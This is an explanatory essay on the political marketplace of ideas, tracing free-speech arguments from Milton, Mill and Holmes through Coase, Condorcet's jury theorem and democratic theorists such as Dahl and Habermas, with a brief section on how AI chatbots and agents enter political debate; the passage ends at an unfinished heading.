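# How AI could affect the political marketplace of ideas

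## What is the political marketplace of ideas?

The political marketplace of ideas is the open contest of claims and arguments through which the citizens of a democracy form their views on public questions. The name comes from a more general doctrine, the marketplace of ideas, which holds that opinions should compete openly so that people can judge them on their merits. The market language came from American judges in the twentieth century, but the idea goes back at least to the English Civil War.

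A nurse has to vote in November on whether her city should cap yearly rent increases. A tenants' group has knocked on her door, the landlords' association has sent her a leaflet, and the local paper has run a piece about a city that tried a cap ten years ago. Her brother, who rents out a flat, thinks the cap is theft, while two of her colleagues want it badly. On her phone she sees a candidate's advertisement, a clip in which the mayor seems to laugh about evictions, and several hundred comments from strangers. She asks a chatbot how rent caps affect the supply of housing. Some of the claims she encounters are about facts, which she could check but mostly doesn't have time to. Others are about how much a tenant's security should count against an owner's freedom. She never hears from some people, such as a tenant who knows a good deal about one landlord but keeps quiet for fear of losing the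 lease. On election day, she and tens of thousands of other voters, who have each heard a different mix of views, decide for the whole city.

### From Milton to Holmes

In 1643 the English Parliament ordered that nobody print a book without a licence. The poet John Milton opposed the order the next year in his pamphlet *Areopagitica*. He argued that truth would not lose if every doctrine could circulate freely: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He also argued that people come to knowledge by reading and disputing, so disagreement is a stage on the way to it: "opinion in good men is but knowledge in the making." He objected that a state that licenses books does this work for its subjects and leaves them to "know nothing but by statute." As Schroeder (2022) points out in *Justice Frankfurter's Contextual Marketplace*, such confidence in truth makes sense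 only if truth is the same for everyone and ordinary people can tell it from falsehood.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill widened Milton's case against the licensing of books into one against silencing any opinion, and held that even a false opinion deserves a hearing. Blasi, a law professor at Columbia, considers *On Liberty* the most widely read and closely studied argument for free speech ever written. The comparison with trade, on which neither Milton nor Mill rested his argument, came from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. of the US Supreme Court in a case about two leaflets.

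In the summer of 1918 the United States was at war with Germany, and President Woodrow Wilson had also sent troops to Russia, where the Bolsheviks had taken power. Five Russian-born anarchists and socialists in New York objected. One of them, Jacob Abrams, bought printing equipment and set it up in a basement. Around 22 August the group distributed 5,000 leaflets, some secretly and some by throwing them from the window of a building where one of the five worked, according to the majority opinion in *Abrams v. United States* (Teaching American History).

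Their lawyer, Harry Weinberger, reproduced both texts in his *Brief for Plaintiffs-in-Error*, written for the Supreme Court. In the English leaflet the group accused Wilson of "shameful, cowardly silence" about the intervention, and added a postscript to say that they hated German militarism more than their rulers did. In the Yiddish one they warned munitions workers that their bullets would kill Russians as well as Germans, and called for a general strike. Prosecutors charged them under the Espionage Act of 1917, which Congress had extended that May to punish "disloyal" language about the form of government and calls to cut war production. The jury convicted all five on every count. Weinberger's brief gives the sentences: twenty years for Abrams, Hyman Lachowsky and Samuel Lipman, fifteen for Mollie Steimer, who was twenty-one, and three for Hyman Rosansky. (Many later summaries give twenty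 years for everyone.)

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Abrams v. United States* in November 1919 by seven votes to two. Justice John Clarke reasoned that people must answer for the likely effects of their acts, and that a strike in the munitions plants would have damaged the war against Germany whatever the defendants felt about Russia. He also denied that they had been trying to change the government "by candid discussion."

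Holmes dissented, and Justice Louis Brandeis joined him. Holmes disagreed with the majority partly over the word "intent," arguing that a person intends a result only when it is the aim of the act. If a patriot thought the country was wasting money on aeroplanes and persuaded it to build fewer, he wrote, nobody would call that a crime, even if the war effort suffered. He also argued that the Constitution lets Congress punish opinion only where there is a present danger of immediate harm or an intent to bring it about, and he saw neither in "a silly leaflet by an unknown man."

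In the best-known passage of his dissent, reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States (1919)*, Holmes concedes that it is "perfectly logical" for people who are certain of their premises and their power to sweep away opposition by law. But people have been certain before, and "time has upset many fighting faiths." Those who realize this may conclude that "free trade in ideas" serves them better, and that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market." Holmes called this the theory of the Constitution, and also an experiment. He added that he was speaking only of opinions and exhortations, since the case involved nothing else, so he had no occasion to consider how his reasoning would apply to a forged recording.

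Holmes's claim is more modest than Milton's. He held that competition is the best available test of truth, not that truth always or even usually wins, as the legal reference entry *Marketplace of Ideas* observes. His letters support this reading. Schroeder recounts that in October 1919, with the Abrams appeal before him, Holmes wrote to the political theorist Harold Laski that he did not believe in free speech "as a theory," though he hoped he would die for it, and that ten years later he described objective truth as "a mirage." Grosshanten (2026), in *The Marketplace of Ideas at the Anocratic Fork*, instead reads Holmes as applying the free-market economics of his day to speech, so that unregulated competition should yield the best ideas just as it yields the best products. Holmes's vocabulary fits this reading, and he had read *On Liberty* earlier in 1919. But he does not say in the passage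 that the winning ideas will be good, and Schroeder seems right that judges added that claim later. Ten Cate, in *Speech, Truth, and Freedom*, likewise finds that Mill and Holmes started from fundamentally different views, although lawyers often group them under this metaphor.

Despite the dissent, the defendants went to prison. In October 1921 the government commuted the sentences of Abrams, Lachowsky, Lipman and Steimer and deported them to Soviet Russia, according to an editor's note in a reprint by 1000 Flowers Publishing (2006). The Cheka, the Soviet secret police, then arrested Steimer twice for political activity, and Soviet Russia deported her too.

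### How judges made the phrase

The comparison had almost no influence for two decades. Holmes heard several more speech cases but, Schroeder notes, never mentioned the market again. It returned in *Thornhill v. Alabama* (1940), when the Supreme Court struck down a state law against picketing because such censorship left ideas no chance to compete "in the market of public opinion." A year later, in *Bridges v. California*, Justice Felix Frankfurter, an old friend of Holmes, tried to limit the idea. He objected that a trial is not a free trade in ideas and that newspapers should not be free to sway one. In *Esquire v. Walker* (1945), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the passage from Holmes's dissent at length as authority against postal officials who wanted to judge the worth of a magazine.

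The phrase itself came out of the Cold War. In January 1953 Justice William O. Douglas published a talk, the American Library Association's *The One Un-American Act*, in which he defended room for revolutionary ideas because the "market place" tests them, "accepting a few, rejecting many." Two months later the Supreme Court overturned the contempt conviction of Edward Rumely, who had refused to tell a congressional committee who was buying political books from him for further distribution (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Rumely (1953)*). Douglas wrote in a separate opinion that such a publisher "bids for the minds of men in the market place of ideas."

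The U.S. Supreme Court considered the rights of readers in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad and deliver it only if the addressee sent back a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*. Douglas, now writing for the Court, found that the card requirement alone violated the First Amendment, because people in vulnerable jobs, such as schoolteachers without tenure, would be afraid to ask for what their government had condemned. Justice William Brennan added that the Constitution protects a right to receive publications as well as to send them, since otherwise there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers." According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time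 of Propaganda*, this was the first time the Court had struck down an act of Congress on First Amendment grounds.

Grosshanten traces the phrase "marketplace of ideas" to Justice Douglas's opinion in *Rumely*, while Schroeder traces it to Justice Brennan's in *Lamont*. They probably differ because Douglas wrote "market place" as two words and Brennan wrote it as one. In 2009 the political scientist Schultz described the phrase as perhaps the most pervasive metaphor in the defence of free speech.

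### What "political" adds

When someone buys a bad kettle, their neighbours are unaffected. In the political marketplace, the buyers are voters, and an idea that persuades enough of them can become law for everyone, including people who never believed it. If a rent cap passes because voters believed a false story about landlords, people who didn't believe the story must still obey the cap and live with the effects of other people's mistake. Each citizen therefore has a stake in what everyone else hears.

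In 1948, the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn defended free speech by arguing that voters are the sovereign in a democracy and so, as Grosshanten summarises him, must be able to hear whatever bears on their decision. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a more optimistic version of this argument in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), describing the First Amendment as resting on the hypothesis that "free debate of ideas will result in the wisest governmental policies." But in the same case the Court upheld the convictions of leaders of the American Communist Party, reasoning that the value of speech must sometimes give way to other considerations.

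The phrase "marketplace of ideas" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can describe how opinion forms, with many speakers competing for attention and belief, and some claims spreading while others disappear. Researchers can test parts of this description, for instance by measuring whether accurate claims persuade better than inaccurate ones. But lawyers mostly use the phrase to argue against censorship, on the grounds that the state should not decide which ideas win. That argument can hold even if the description is inaccurate. Someone who expects voters to believe a good deal of nonsense may still refuse to let officials decide what counts as nonsense, because officials can also be wrong and have a stake in the answer. Holmes's own position was close to this. Grosshanten, by contrast, concludes from the spread of political misinformation that American free speech law must change.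 The spread of misinformation is not enough to support that conclusion, which also depends on regulators doing less damage than the falsehoods.

### Where AI enters

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The nurse's chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. After this general training, the developer trains the model further to shape its behavior, for example to answer questions politely, refuse certain requests or argue persuasively. This later stage, called post-training, matters politically because a company can use it to change how a chatbot discusses rent caps without any user seeing the change.

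A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. The clip of the laughing mayor may be one. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can use tools such as a web browser and carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Some of the several hundred commenters could be agents, and the nurse couldn't easily tell.

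In late 2026, the strongest AI systems can argue fluently on almost any policy question. They also work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI.

### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Suppose researchers want to know whether talking with a chatbot makes people favour the rent cap. They can test this with a randomised experiment. Surveying people who have already had such a conversation could mislead them, because people who ask about the cap may be more likely to support it already. In the experiment, the researchers recruit, say, 1,000 people and ask each to rate their support for the cap from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that argues for the cap, and the control group talks with one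 about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone rates their support again.

Imagine that both groups start at an average of 50, and that the treatment group ends at 56 and the control group at 51. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

(56 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 5 percentage points.

The control group's one-point change shows how far people's answers shift without any persuasion, perhaps because answering the same question twice made them think. Because assignment was random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, including in income, politics and traits that nobody measured.

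Chance can still produce a gap, so researchers report a range around the estimate. If individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, and each group has 500 people, the margin of error is about 1.96 × 20 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or 2.5 points. The true effect plausibly lies between 2.5 and 7.5 points. With only 50 people in each group, the margin would be nearly 8 points, and we would learn very little from the same result.

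Percentage points also measure differences in the share of people who do something. If 40% of the control group and 45% of the treatment group say they will vote for the cap, the effect is again five percentage points. The same result is also a 12.5% rise, which sounds more impressive.

An average shift of five points on the scale could change many votes or few, depending on who shifted. A person who goes from 48 to 53 may have changed sides, while a person who goes from 10 to 15 still opposes the cap. The average is also the same whether everybody moved by five points or one person in ten moved by fifty. Careful experimenters therefore ask about intended votes as well as ratings, and some go back to the same people weeks later to see how much of the change remains. The setting is still artificial, because the participants gave one speaker their attention, often for pay, whereas the nurse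 will see the landlords' leaflet when she puts down her phone.

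## When does open competition between ideas favour the truth?

Holmes did not explain why the ideas that win a competition should tend to be true. Mill had tried to sixty years earlier, in *On Liberty*. He says that an opinion someone wants to silence may be true, partly true or false, and he defends free discussion in each case. Each defence relies on different abilities in the people listening.

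### Mill's three arguments

Suppose first that the silenced opinion is true. The people who suppress it are sure it is false, but people have been sure and wrong before. Mill's examples include the judges of Socrates and the emperor Marcus Aurelius, a just and learned man who persecuted the Christians. Mill also considers the objection that governments act on fallible judgement whenever they levy a tax or go to war, and nobody concludes that they should stop, so they should also be free to ban an opinion they honestly think dangerous. He answers that we may treat an opinion as true because people have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed, but not in order to stop them from refuting it. If a government bases a tax on a mistaken theory, its critics can point out the mistake as long as they are allowed to speak.

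This argument can hold even if most listeners are poor judges. Mill thought that on any question that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. He relied instead on human errors being "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them through experience and discussion, provided somebody presents the facts and arguments. He didn't expect this to happen quickly. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat, and wrote that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. The advantage of a true opinion, in his view, is that people will keep rediscovering it over the ages, until it reappears at a time when nobody can suppress it. This can take far longer than an election campaign, so it is little help to voters.

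Mill thought the most common case was the second, in which each side has part of the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation and progress, and Rousseau attacked both. Mill judged the admirers to be nearer the truth, but thought Rousseau supplied what they had missed, such as the worth of a simple life. For the same reason, he thought politics needed both a party of order and a party of reform. In the dispute over the rent cap, the landlords could be right that a cap discourages building, and the tenants could be right that sudden rent increases force families out.

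Somebody then has to listen to both sides and put the parts together. Mill admitted that committed partisans mostly won't. He wrote that free discussion often makes them more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He relied instead on "the calmer and more disinterested bystander." How well his argument works therefore depends on how many such bystanders there are and whether they hear both sides.

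Mill wanted people to hear even false opinions. He argued that people whose beliefs are never challenged forget the reasons for them and eventually forget what they mean, so that even a true belief becomes "a dead dogma." He insisted that people hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, since a teacher's summary of the other side is usually weak. He was asking a lot of listeners, who need the time and patience to follow the best version of a view they reject, and he estimated that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people had never done this. Of Mill's arguments, this one has the least to do with which idea wins, because it concerns how well people understand the winning idea.

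### What a market rewards

Many later defenders of free speech relied on the comparison with trade. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox took the comparison literally. They examined and rejected the thesis that people will possess more truth in total if market forces alone regulate speech.

Part of their objection is that a perfectly competitive market supplies what buyers are willing to pay for, at the lowest cost. If readers want horoscopes, an efficient market will give them plenty of cheap, well-written ones. True ideas do well in such a market only as far as people want and can recognise them.

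True ideas can be hard to recognise. Someone who buys a kettle soon learns whether it boils water, but someone who buys a news report doesn't know beforehand what it will contain and, as Goldman and Cox point out, may still be unable to tell afterwards whether it is true. They cite the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. By the same logic, if careful reporting costs more than invention and readers can't tell them apart, careful reporters will struggle to compete. *The competition of ideas* lists perfect information among the conditions a market needs to operate effectively, meaning that everyone knows the characteristics of the goods. For ideas, that would include knowing which ones are true, so competition would not be needed to identify them.

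Joo argues in *The Worst Test of Truth* that lawyers who defend free speech on the grounds that free markets produce truth misdescribe economic markets. States that let companies compete still punish them for lying to investors.

In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, the economist Ronald Coase (1974) asked why the people who most want governments to regulate goods are so often the people who most want them to leave ideas alone. He saw no fundamental difference between the two markets. In both, producers have some reasons to be honest and some to be dishonest, consumers know only part of what they need to know, and regulators mean well but are often incompetent and open to pressure from special interests.

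Coase thought the usual economic arguments for regulation applied more strongly to ideas than to goods. A person who spreads a harmful proposal doesn't compensate those it hurts. He doubted that the public was any better at judging economic policies than at choosing food. He added that false statements fill newspapers and political speeches, yet everyone would dismiss a proposal for a Federal Press Commission modelled on the agency that polices advertising. He attributed this difference in treatment to the self-interest and self-esteem of intellectuals, who trade in ideas for a living. British newspapers, for instance, accepted a state-controlled broadcasting monopoly because they feared commercial stations would take their advertisers, and in its early years the BBC could not broadcast news before seven in the evening.

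Coase argued that, to be consistent, anyone who thinks government too incompetent to regulate ideas should want less regulation of goods, and anyone who trusts it to regulate goods should be willing to consider more regulation of ideas. But he passes over the conflict of interest in regulating political argument. An official who does so is regulating criticism of the government, whereas a food inspector has no special reason to want bad food on sale. Coase did allow that the weight of each consideration varies from market to market, and this one should weigh heavily in the market for political ideas.

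### Demand for justifications

Coase also remarked that the public is usually more interested in the struggle between truth and falsehood than in the truth itself. The philosopher Daniel Williams gives a more specific account in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), arguing that people often want to hold a belief for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as because it is comforting or shows loyalty to their group. But they can't simply choose to believe it. No sum of money could get someone to believe that the moon is made of cheese. They need reasons that look to them like real evidence, and when many people want the same belief, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying those reasons.

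If Williams is right, more competition produces better justifications for people's beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. Rival columnists who all want to reassure the same party's supporters will get better at it, and the clumsy ones will lose their readers. Much of what these columnists write may also be true. Williams cites research by Puglisi and Snyder, who found that newspapers with mainly Democratic readers gave more coverage to scandals involving Republican politicians, and newspapers with mainly Republican readers gave more to scandals involving Democrats, which they could do without printing anything false.

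Some people who choose news they expect to agree with may just trust the outlets that have seemed right before, which is reasonable. Williams replies that some partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side, and that people who accept that a story favourable to their party was wrong go on supporting the party as much as before. He also notes that Republican voters largely went along when their party changed its positions on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump. This suggests that many of them were not much attached to the old positions and wanted to believe that their side deserved to win. The evidence fits his account but does not settle it, since people could also pay to avoid an opponent's arguments because they find them irritating. Williams himself calls the article speculative.

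### Testing the claim

In *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas*, Ho and Schauer (2015) separate three claims that researchers could check: that an idea's being true makes people more likely to accept it, that a society with open discussion is more likely to arrive at the truth, and that many people judge better than one. They set aside one possible reading of Holmes, that the right policy in a democracy is by definition whichever one wins, because it leaves nothing to test.

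The first is hard to test, because an experimenter can't easily make the same statement by the same speaker true for some listeners and false for others. Psychologists have found, discouragingly, that listeners tend to believe a confident speaker, although confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that they are more likely to believe a claim they have heard repeatedly.

On the second claim, Ho and Schauer describe an experiment by MacNeil and Sherif that imitates how ideas pass between generations. Groups estimated the movement of a still point of light that appeared to move in the dark because of an optical illusion. Planted participants gave wrong answers, and newcomers gradually replaced the earlier members. The groups adopted the planted answers when these were plausible. After the planted participants had left, later generations drifted back to the estimates that people give without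 prompting. These were also wrong, since the light never moved.

The evidence on groups is also mixed. Groups tend to beat individuals on problems with a demonstrable answer, such as mathematics. On matters of judgement, whether they do better depends on the circumstances, and they make poor use of information that only a few members have.

A short experiment may also miss how people adapt. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have won a military medal. Such a lie might fool most people in a laboratory, but Ho and Schauer argue that more lies in the real world would make listeners more suspicious and give somebody a reason to publish a list of real winners. A ban could even cause more lies to go undetected if people relied on it and stopped checking.

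Ho and Schauer also studied laws that restrict speech in particular places. Using data on over 1.3 million voters in Manhattan and in Hudson County, New Jersey, they found suggestive evidence that bans on campaigning near polling places reduced turnout among Hudson County voters who lived inside the restricted zones, perhaps because nothing reminded them of the election. After a 2000 Massachusetts law limited how closely people could approach patients outside abortion clinics, the abortion rate, if anything, fell, possibly because opponents of abortion protested less and persuaded more. Ho and Schauer describe both findings as tentative, but both suggest that rules about speech can have effects their supporters did not intend.

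### The censor also errs

Defenders of free discussion can accept most of these criticisms and still ask what would do better. Ho and Schauer recognise that the case for open competition was always a comparison with the alternatives, and the traditional alternative is for the government to decide which ideas may circulate. Even Goldman and Cox, who reject the market thesis, call the state a suspect regulator because it isn't always disinterested and may not be competent to identify the truth.

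Restricting speech seems to help in some settings. An American judge may exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury much more than it informs them. But a trial has a narrow question, an advocate for each side, a right of appeal and a judge who should have nothing to gain from the outcome. A ministry in charge of election news would lack most of these. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, adds that knowing people hold a false belief is valuable, especially if many do. If a government bans people from expressing the belief, those who could have answered it may not find out how far it has spread.

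This reply is strong against a censor who decides which opinions voters may hear, but weaker as a defence of the status quo, because a government can also make rules that don't favour any opinion, such as requiring political advertisers to say who paid. Coase made the related point that when newspapers keep their sources secret, readers can't easily judge how much to believe a story.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

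There is a more hopeful possibility, which is that a large number of mediocre judges might make a good one. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave this idea an exact form in 1785. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct regardless of what anyone thinks. The theorem has two further assumptions:

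- Competence: each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches certainty.

Take three voters who are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

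0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.166 + 0.408 = 0.575.

A majority of three voters is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than one voter. For 101 voters, we could add up the probabilities of every case from 51 correct votes to 101, but a bell curve gives nearly the same answer more easily. On average, 101 × 0.55 = 55.55 voters are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. A correct majority needs at least 51 votes, and since votes are whole numbers, we place the cut-off at 50.5. That is 5.05 votes, or 1.01 standard deviations, below the average. About 84% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

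By the same arithmetic, the majority of a large group is usually wrong if each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that 10,001 people are each right 49% of the time. On average about 4,900 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 50. A correct majority requires at least 5,001 people to be right, which is about two standard deviations above the average, so the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A misleading campaign that lowered each voter's accuracy from 51% to 49% could therefore cut the majority's chance of being right from about 98% to about 2%.

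### When voters share a source

Real voters are not independent, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption that they are "notoriously violated." A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but people who read the same article are still influenced by it, and if it was wrong, they will tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose that each of our 101 voters follows a shared source with probability 0.2, and otherwise judges independently and is right 55% of the time as before. The source could be a newspaper, a broadcaster or a chatbot, and it is right 60% of the time. Each voter's accuracy rises:

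0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.56.

If these voters were still independent, their majority would now be right about 89% of the time. To find how often it is actually right, we have to consider separately the cases where the source is right and the cases where it is wrong.

When the source is right, everyone who follows it is right, and so are 55% of the others. Each voter is then right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64, and the majority of 101 is right about 99.8% of the time. When the source is wrong, all its followers are wrong, and each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. The majority is then right only about 11% of the time. The first situation occurs 60% of the time and the second 40%:

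0.6 × 0.998 + 0.4 × 0.112 = 0.644.

The majority is right about 64% of the time, down from 84% before the source existed, even though every voter has become more accurate.

Adding voters makes this worse. In a very large electorate, the majority is almost always right when the source is right and almost always wrong when the source is wrong. Its accuracy therefore approaches the source's own 60%, even though four-fifths of voters ignore the source. A group of 35 would do better, at about 67%. The source decides the outcome in a large electorate once more than one voter in eleven follows it, because a wrong source then pulls voters' average accuracy below one half. With fewer followers, the independent voters outvote them.

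A shared source can help. If this one were right 90% of the time, the majority of the 101 voters would be right about 91% of the time, which is better than without it. But a very large electorate sharing the source still couldn't do better than 90%, whereas the majority of an equally large group of independent voters would almost always be right.

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more modest theorem for voters who share influences, under which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups." It requires that circumstances favour good judgement at least as often as they mislead to the same degree. For instance, situations in which voters are right 55% of the time must be at least as common as those in which they are right 45% of the time. My example with the source that is right 60% of the time breaks this condition, because voters have a 44% chance of being right on four occasions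 in ten and never have a 56% chance, which is why 35 people can outperform a million. Education hardly seems to matter in Condorcet's version, because a big enough crowd makes up for almost any weakness in its members, but once crowds are fallible, it matters how well people cope with misleading evidence.

These theorems apply only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a rent cap would reduce construction. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct way to weigh a tenant's security against an owner's freedom.

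### What competition needs

Independence in this sense can conflict with the discussion that Mill wanted. People who argue with each other influence each other, which makes them more likely to share mistakes, but they may also learn something and judge better. The benefit outweighs the risk of shared mistakes when people bring different evidence and can still disagree at the end. Discussion is much less valuable when their evidence all comes from the same source. People also need some competence on the specific question, because being right about most things doesn't help if the available evidence on this one misleads nearly everyone.

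People must also be able to detect errors. Economists have shown that sellers can have good reason to disclose even unflattering facts, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet. Goldman and Cox point out that this works only where buyers can verify what they hear and liars face a penalty. Political claims often meet neither condition, particularly forecasts of a policy's effects, which voters can't check until after they have voted.

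Finally, corrections depend on newcomers being able to enter the market easily. Economists call entry free when a newcomer pays no more to get in than established sellers did, and the internet has brought the marketplace of ideas much closer to that standard, since anyone can start a blog. But publishing a correction doesn't mean that the people who saw the mistake will see it, or that voters will see it before election day. Goldman and Cox cite evidence that even in physics, where readers are experts and journals print notices of error, the notices do little to stop the original mistakes from spreading.

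## What conditions does democratic discussion need?

Theorists of democracy want discussion both to produce accurate beliefs and to be fair to the people bound by its outcome. Suppose the voters of a town hold accurate beliefs about every question on the ballot, but a committee of landowners chose the questions. The town doesn't govern itself, even though competition between ideas has worked there.

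Democratic discussion is the exchange of information and arguments through which citizens form their political views. Most of it is informal. In Boston Review, the philosopher Joshua Cohen says it happens "at work, in churches and parks, in families and at school," and suggests that elections would do little to hold officials to account without it. Theorists usually reserve "deliberation" for organised, reasoned discussion, such as a town meeting or a parliamentary debate.

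### Dahl's criteria

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, imagines an association whose members ask someone to write its constitution. They refuse to hand decisions to the ablest few, because nobody among them is so much wiser that their views should automatically prevail, and because everyone can learn what they need to know. The constitution must therefore treat all members as equally qualified to take part. Dahl derives five criteria from this. Two of them, equal votes and the inclusion of nearly all adults, settle who decides. The other three concern discussion:

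- Effective participation: before the association adopts a policy, all members have equal and effective opportunities to make their views known to the others.
- Enlightened understanding: within reasonable limits of time, each member has equal and effective opportunities to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
- Control of the agenda: the members, and nobody else, decide which matters come up for decision and how.

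According to Dahl, the members are equally qualified only if they have opportunities to learn. On this view, anyone who ruins the information that citizens rely on also weakens the argument for letting them decide.

Dahl explains why the agenda matters by imagining a few members who want the largest property owners always to win. They propose a constitution under which everyone may speak, learn and vote equally, but only on matters approved by an executive committee open only to the largest property owners, so no proposal that threatens those owners ever reaches a vote. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) sets Dahl's criterion beside an older remark that whoever defines the alternatives holds the supreme instrument of power.

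Millions of people can't meet in one room, so Dahl then asks which institutions a whole country needs. He lists six: elected officials; free, fair and frequent elections; freedom of expression; alternative sources of information; independent associations such as parties; and inclusive citizenship. He defines freedom of expression as a right to speak on political matters "without danger of severe punishment" and a right to hear what others say. For alternative sources, citizens must have a right to look for independent information, and such information must actually exist, outside the control of the government or any other single political group.

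Citizens need these freedoms well before election day. Dahl's earlier table of requirements, in *Democratization and Public Opposition*, lists free expression and alternative sources of information among the things people need to form preferences at all. A person who has only ever heard one account of the economy may vote freely without having had much chance to work out what she wants.

### Meiklejohn's town meeting

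Alexander Meiklejohn argued that voters must hear whatever bears on their decision, and he used a town meeting as an example. In the passage from his 1948 book reprinted in USC's *Readings for Tools 1*, the meeting must decide whether and where to build a school. In his view, the facts and interests must reach the voters, as far as time allows, in a form that lets them compare the alternatives.

For Meiklejohn, the essential thing is "not that everyone shall speak, but that everything worth saying shall be said." If twenty like-minded citizens have agreed on an argument and one of them has read it out, a competent moderator won't let the other nineteen read it again. If 600 people divided a three-hour meeting equally, each would get 18 seconds. Meiklejohn would instead give each conflicting point of view a share of the time. The moderator may cut off repetition but may never exclude a view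 for being false, dangerous or un-American, since judging that is the voters' job.

This gives the moderator a good deal of power to decide which views are distinct and which contributions are worth hearing. It also loses information that Dahl's equal opportunities protect, namely how many people hold each view. The nineteen who stay silent would add no new argument, but the town has reason to know that they share the speaker's view. The town can learn this from a show of hands, without nineteen more speeches, provided that each hand belongs to a resident.

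### Habermas and the better argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this area of life its usual name, the public sphere. *The Public Sphere* (Habermas, 1974), an encyclopedia article first published in German in 1964, defines it as the part of social life in which something like public opinion can form. Part of it forms whenever private people gather to discuss matters of general interest, free to assemble and to publish what they think. All citizens must have access. The state is not part of the public sphere, but it must let the public see what it is doing, for instance by opening court hearings. Habermas distinguishes public opinion from the prejudices and habits of mind that exist in any society, because public opinion requires people to reason together about how rulers use their power.

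Habermas dates the public sphere to the eighteenth century, when most people had no access to it. Dahl points out that women in France, Belgium and Switzerland could not vote until after the Second World War, even though these countries already called themselves democracies. Habermas's definition is therefore better understood as a standard than as a description of any past society.

In later work he asked what makes the result of a discussion deserve acceptance. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, describes argument as a "cooperative competition" and names four features it must have:

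1. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out.
2. All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. Participants mean what they say.
4. No external or internal coercion affects them, so that only the better reasons move them to say yes or no.

Habermas's rules require that a discussion include everyone on equal terms, so that it considers everyone's interests, and that it be free of deception and coercion, so that only "the unforced force of the better argument" decides the matter. He thinks of them as assumptions people already make whenever they argue seriously, not as regulations for a chairperson to enforce. For example, someone who learns that half the room had received threats will no longer believe that the argument persuaded those people. Habermas worked out the rules for moral questions, but he says the principle behind them also applies to political legislators.

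Holmes also described a competition between ideas, but for Habermas it matters why people accepted the winning idea. If they accepted it because they were threatened or deceived, their acceptance is not evidence that the idea was good.

### Reasons that other citizens could accept

People who follow different religions and philosophies may argue sincerely and never change each other's minds. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls (1997) proposed that on fundamental questions they should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, "and not as dominated or manipulated." Others must be able to accept these reasons, not just understand them. Servetus, a theologian whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted him executed, but nobody could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons.

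Rawls's rule of public reason is narrower than critics often assume. It covers only constitutional essentials and basic justice, and it applies to judges, officials and candidates, not to the media, churches or conversation between neighbours. Ordinary citizens have a moral duty to hold officials to the rule, but not a legal one, because a law enforcing it would conflict with freedom of speech. Rawls also wanted public financing of elections, to free discussion from "the curse of money."

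Joshua Cohen extended the demand for reasons to the whole democratic order. Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes Cohen's description of a society whose members justify its terms to each other "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens." Real citizens are seldom equal in power. In a later text, discussed in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen acknowledged that he and Habermas had both assumed away such inequalities to present an ideal.

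In *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, Cohen and the political scientist Archon Fung say that democratic discussion through actual media requires basic liberties of speech and association. It also requires good and equal chances to do four things: speak to a public audience, get information from reliable sources, hear a range of views, and join with others to pursue shared concerns. They add that rights won't be enough unless most people also care about the truth, the common good and treating each other civilly. By these standards, twentieth-century newspapers and broadcasters did fairly well at providing reliable information but badly at letting people speak. Social media has generally done better at letting people speak and worse at providing reliable information. In a later article, *Democratic Responsibility in the Digital Public Sphere* (2023), Cohen and Fung say that citizens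 must be able to distinguish information from propaganda, including when they are the ones posting.

### Five conditions

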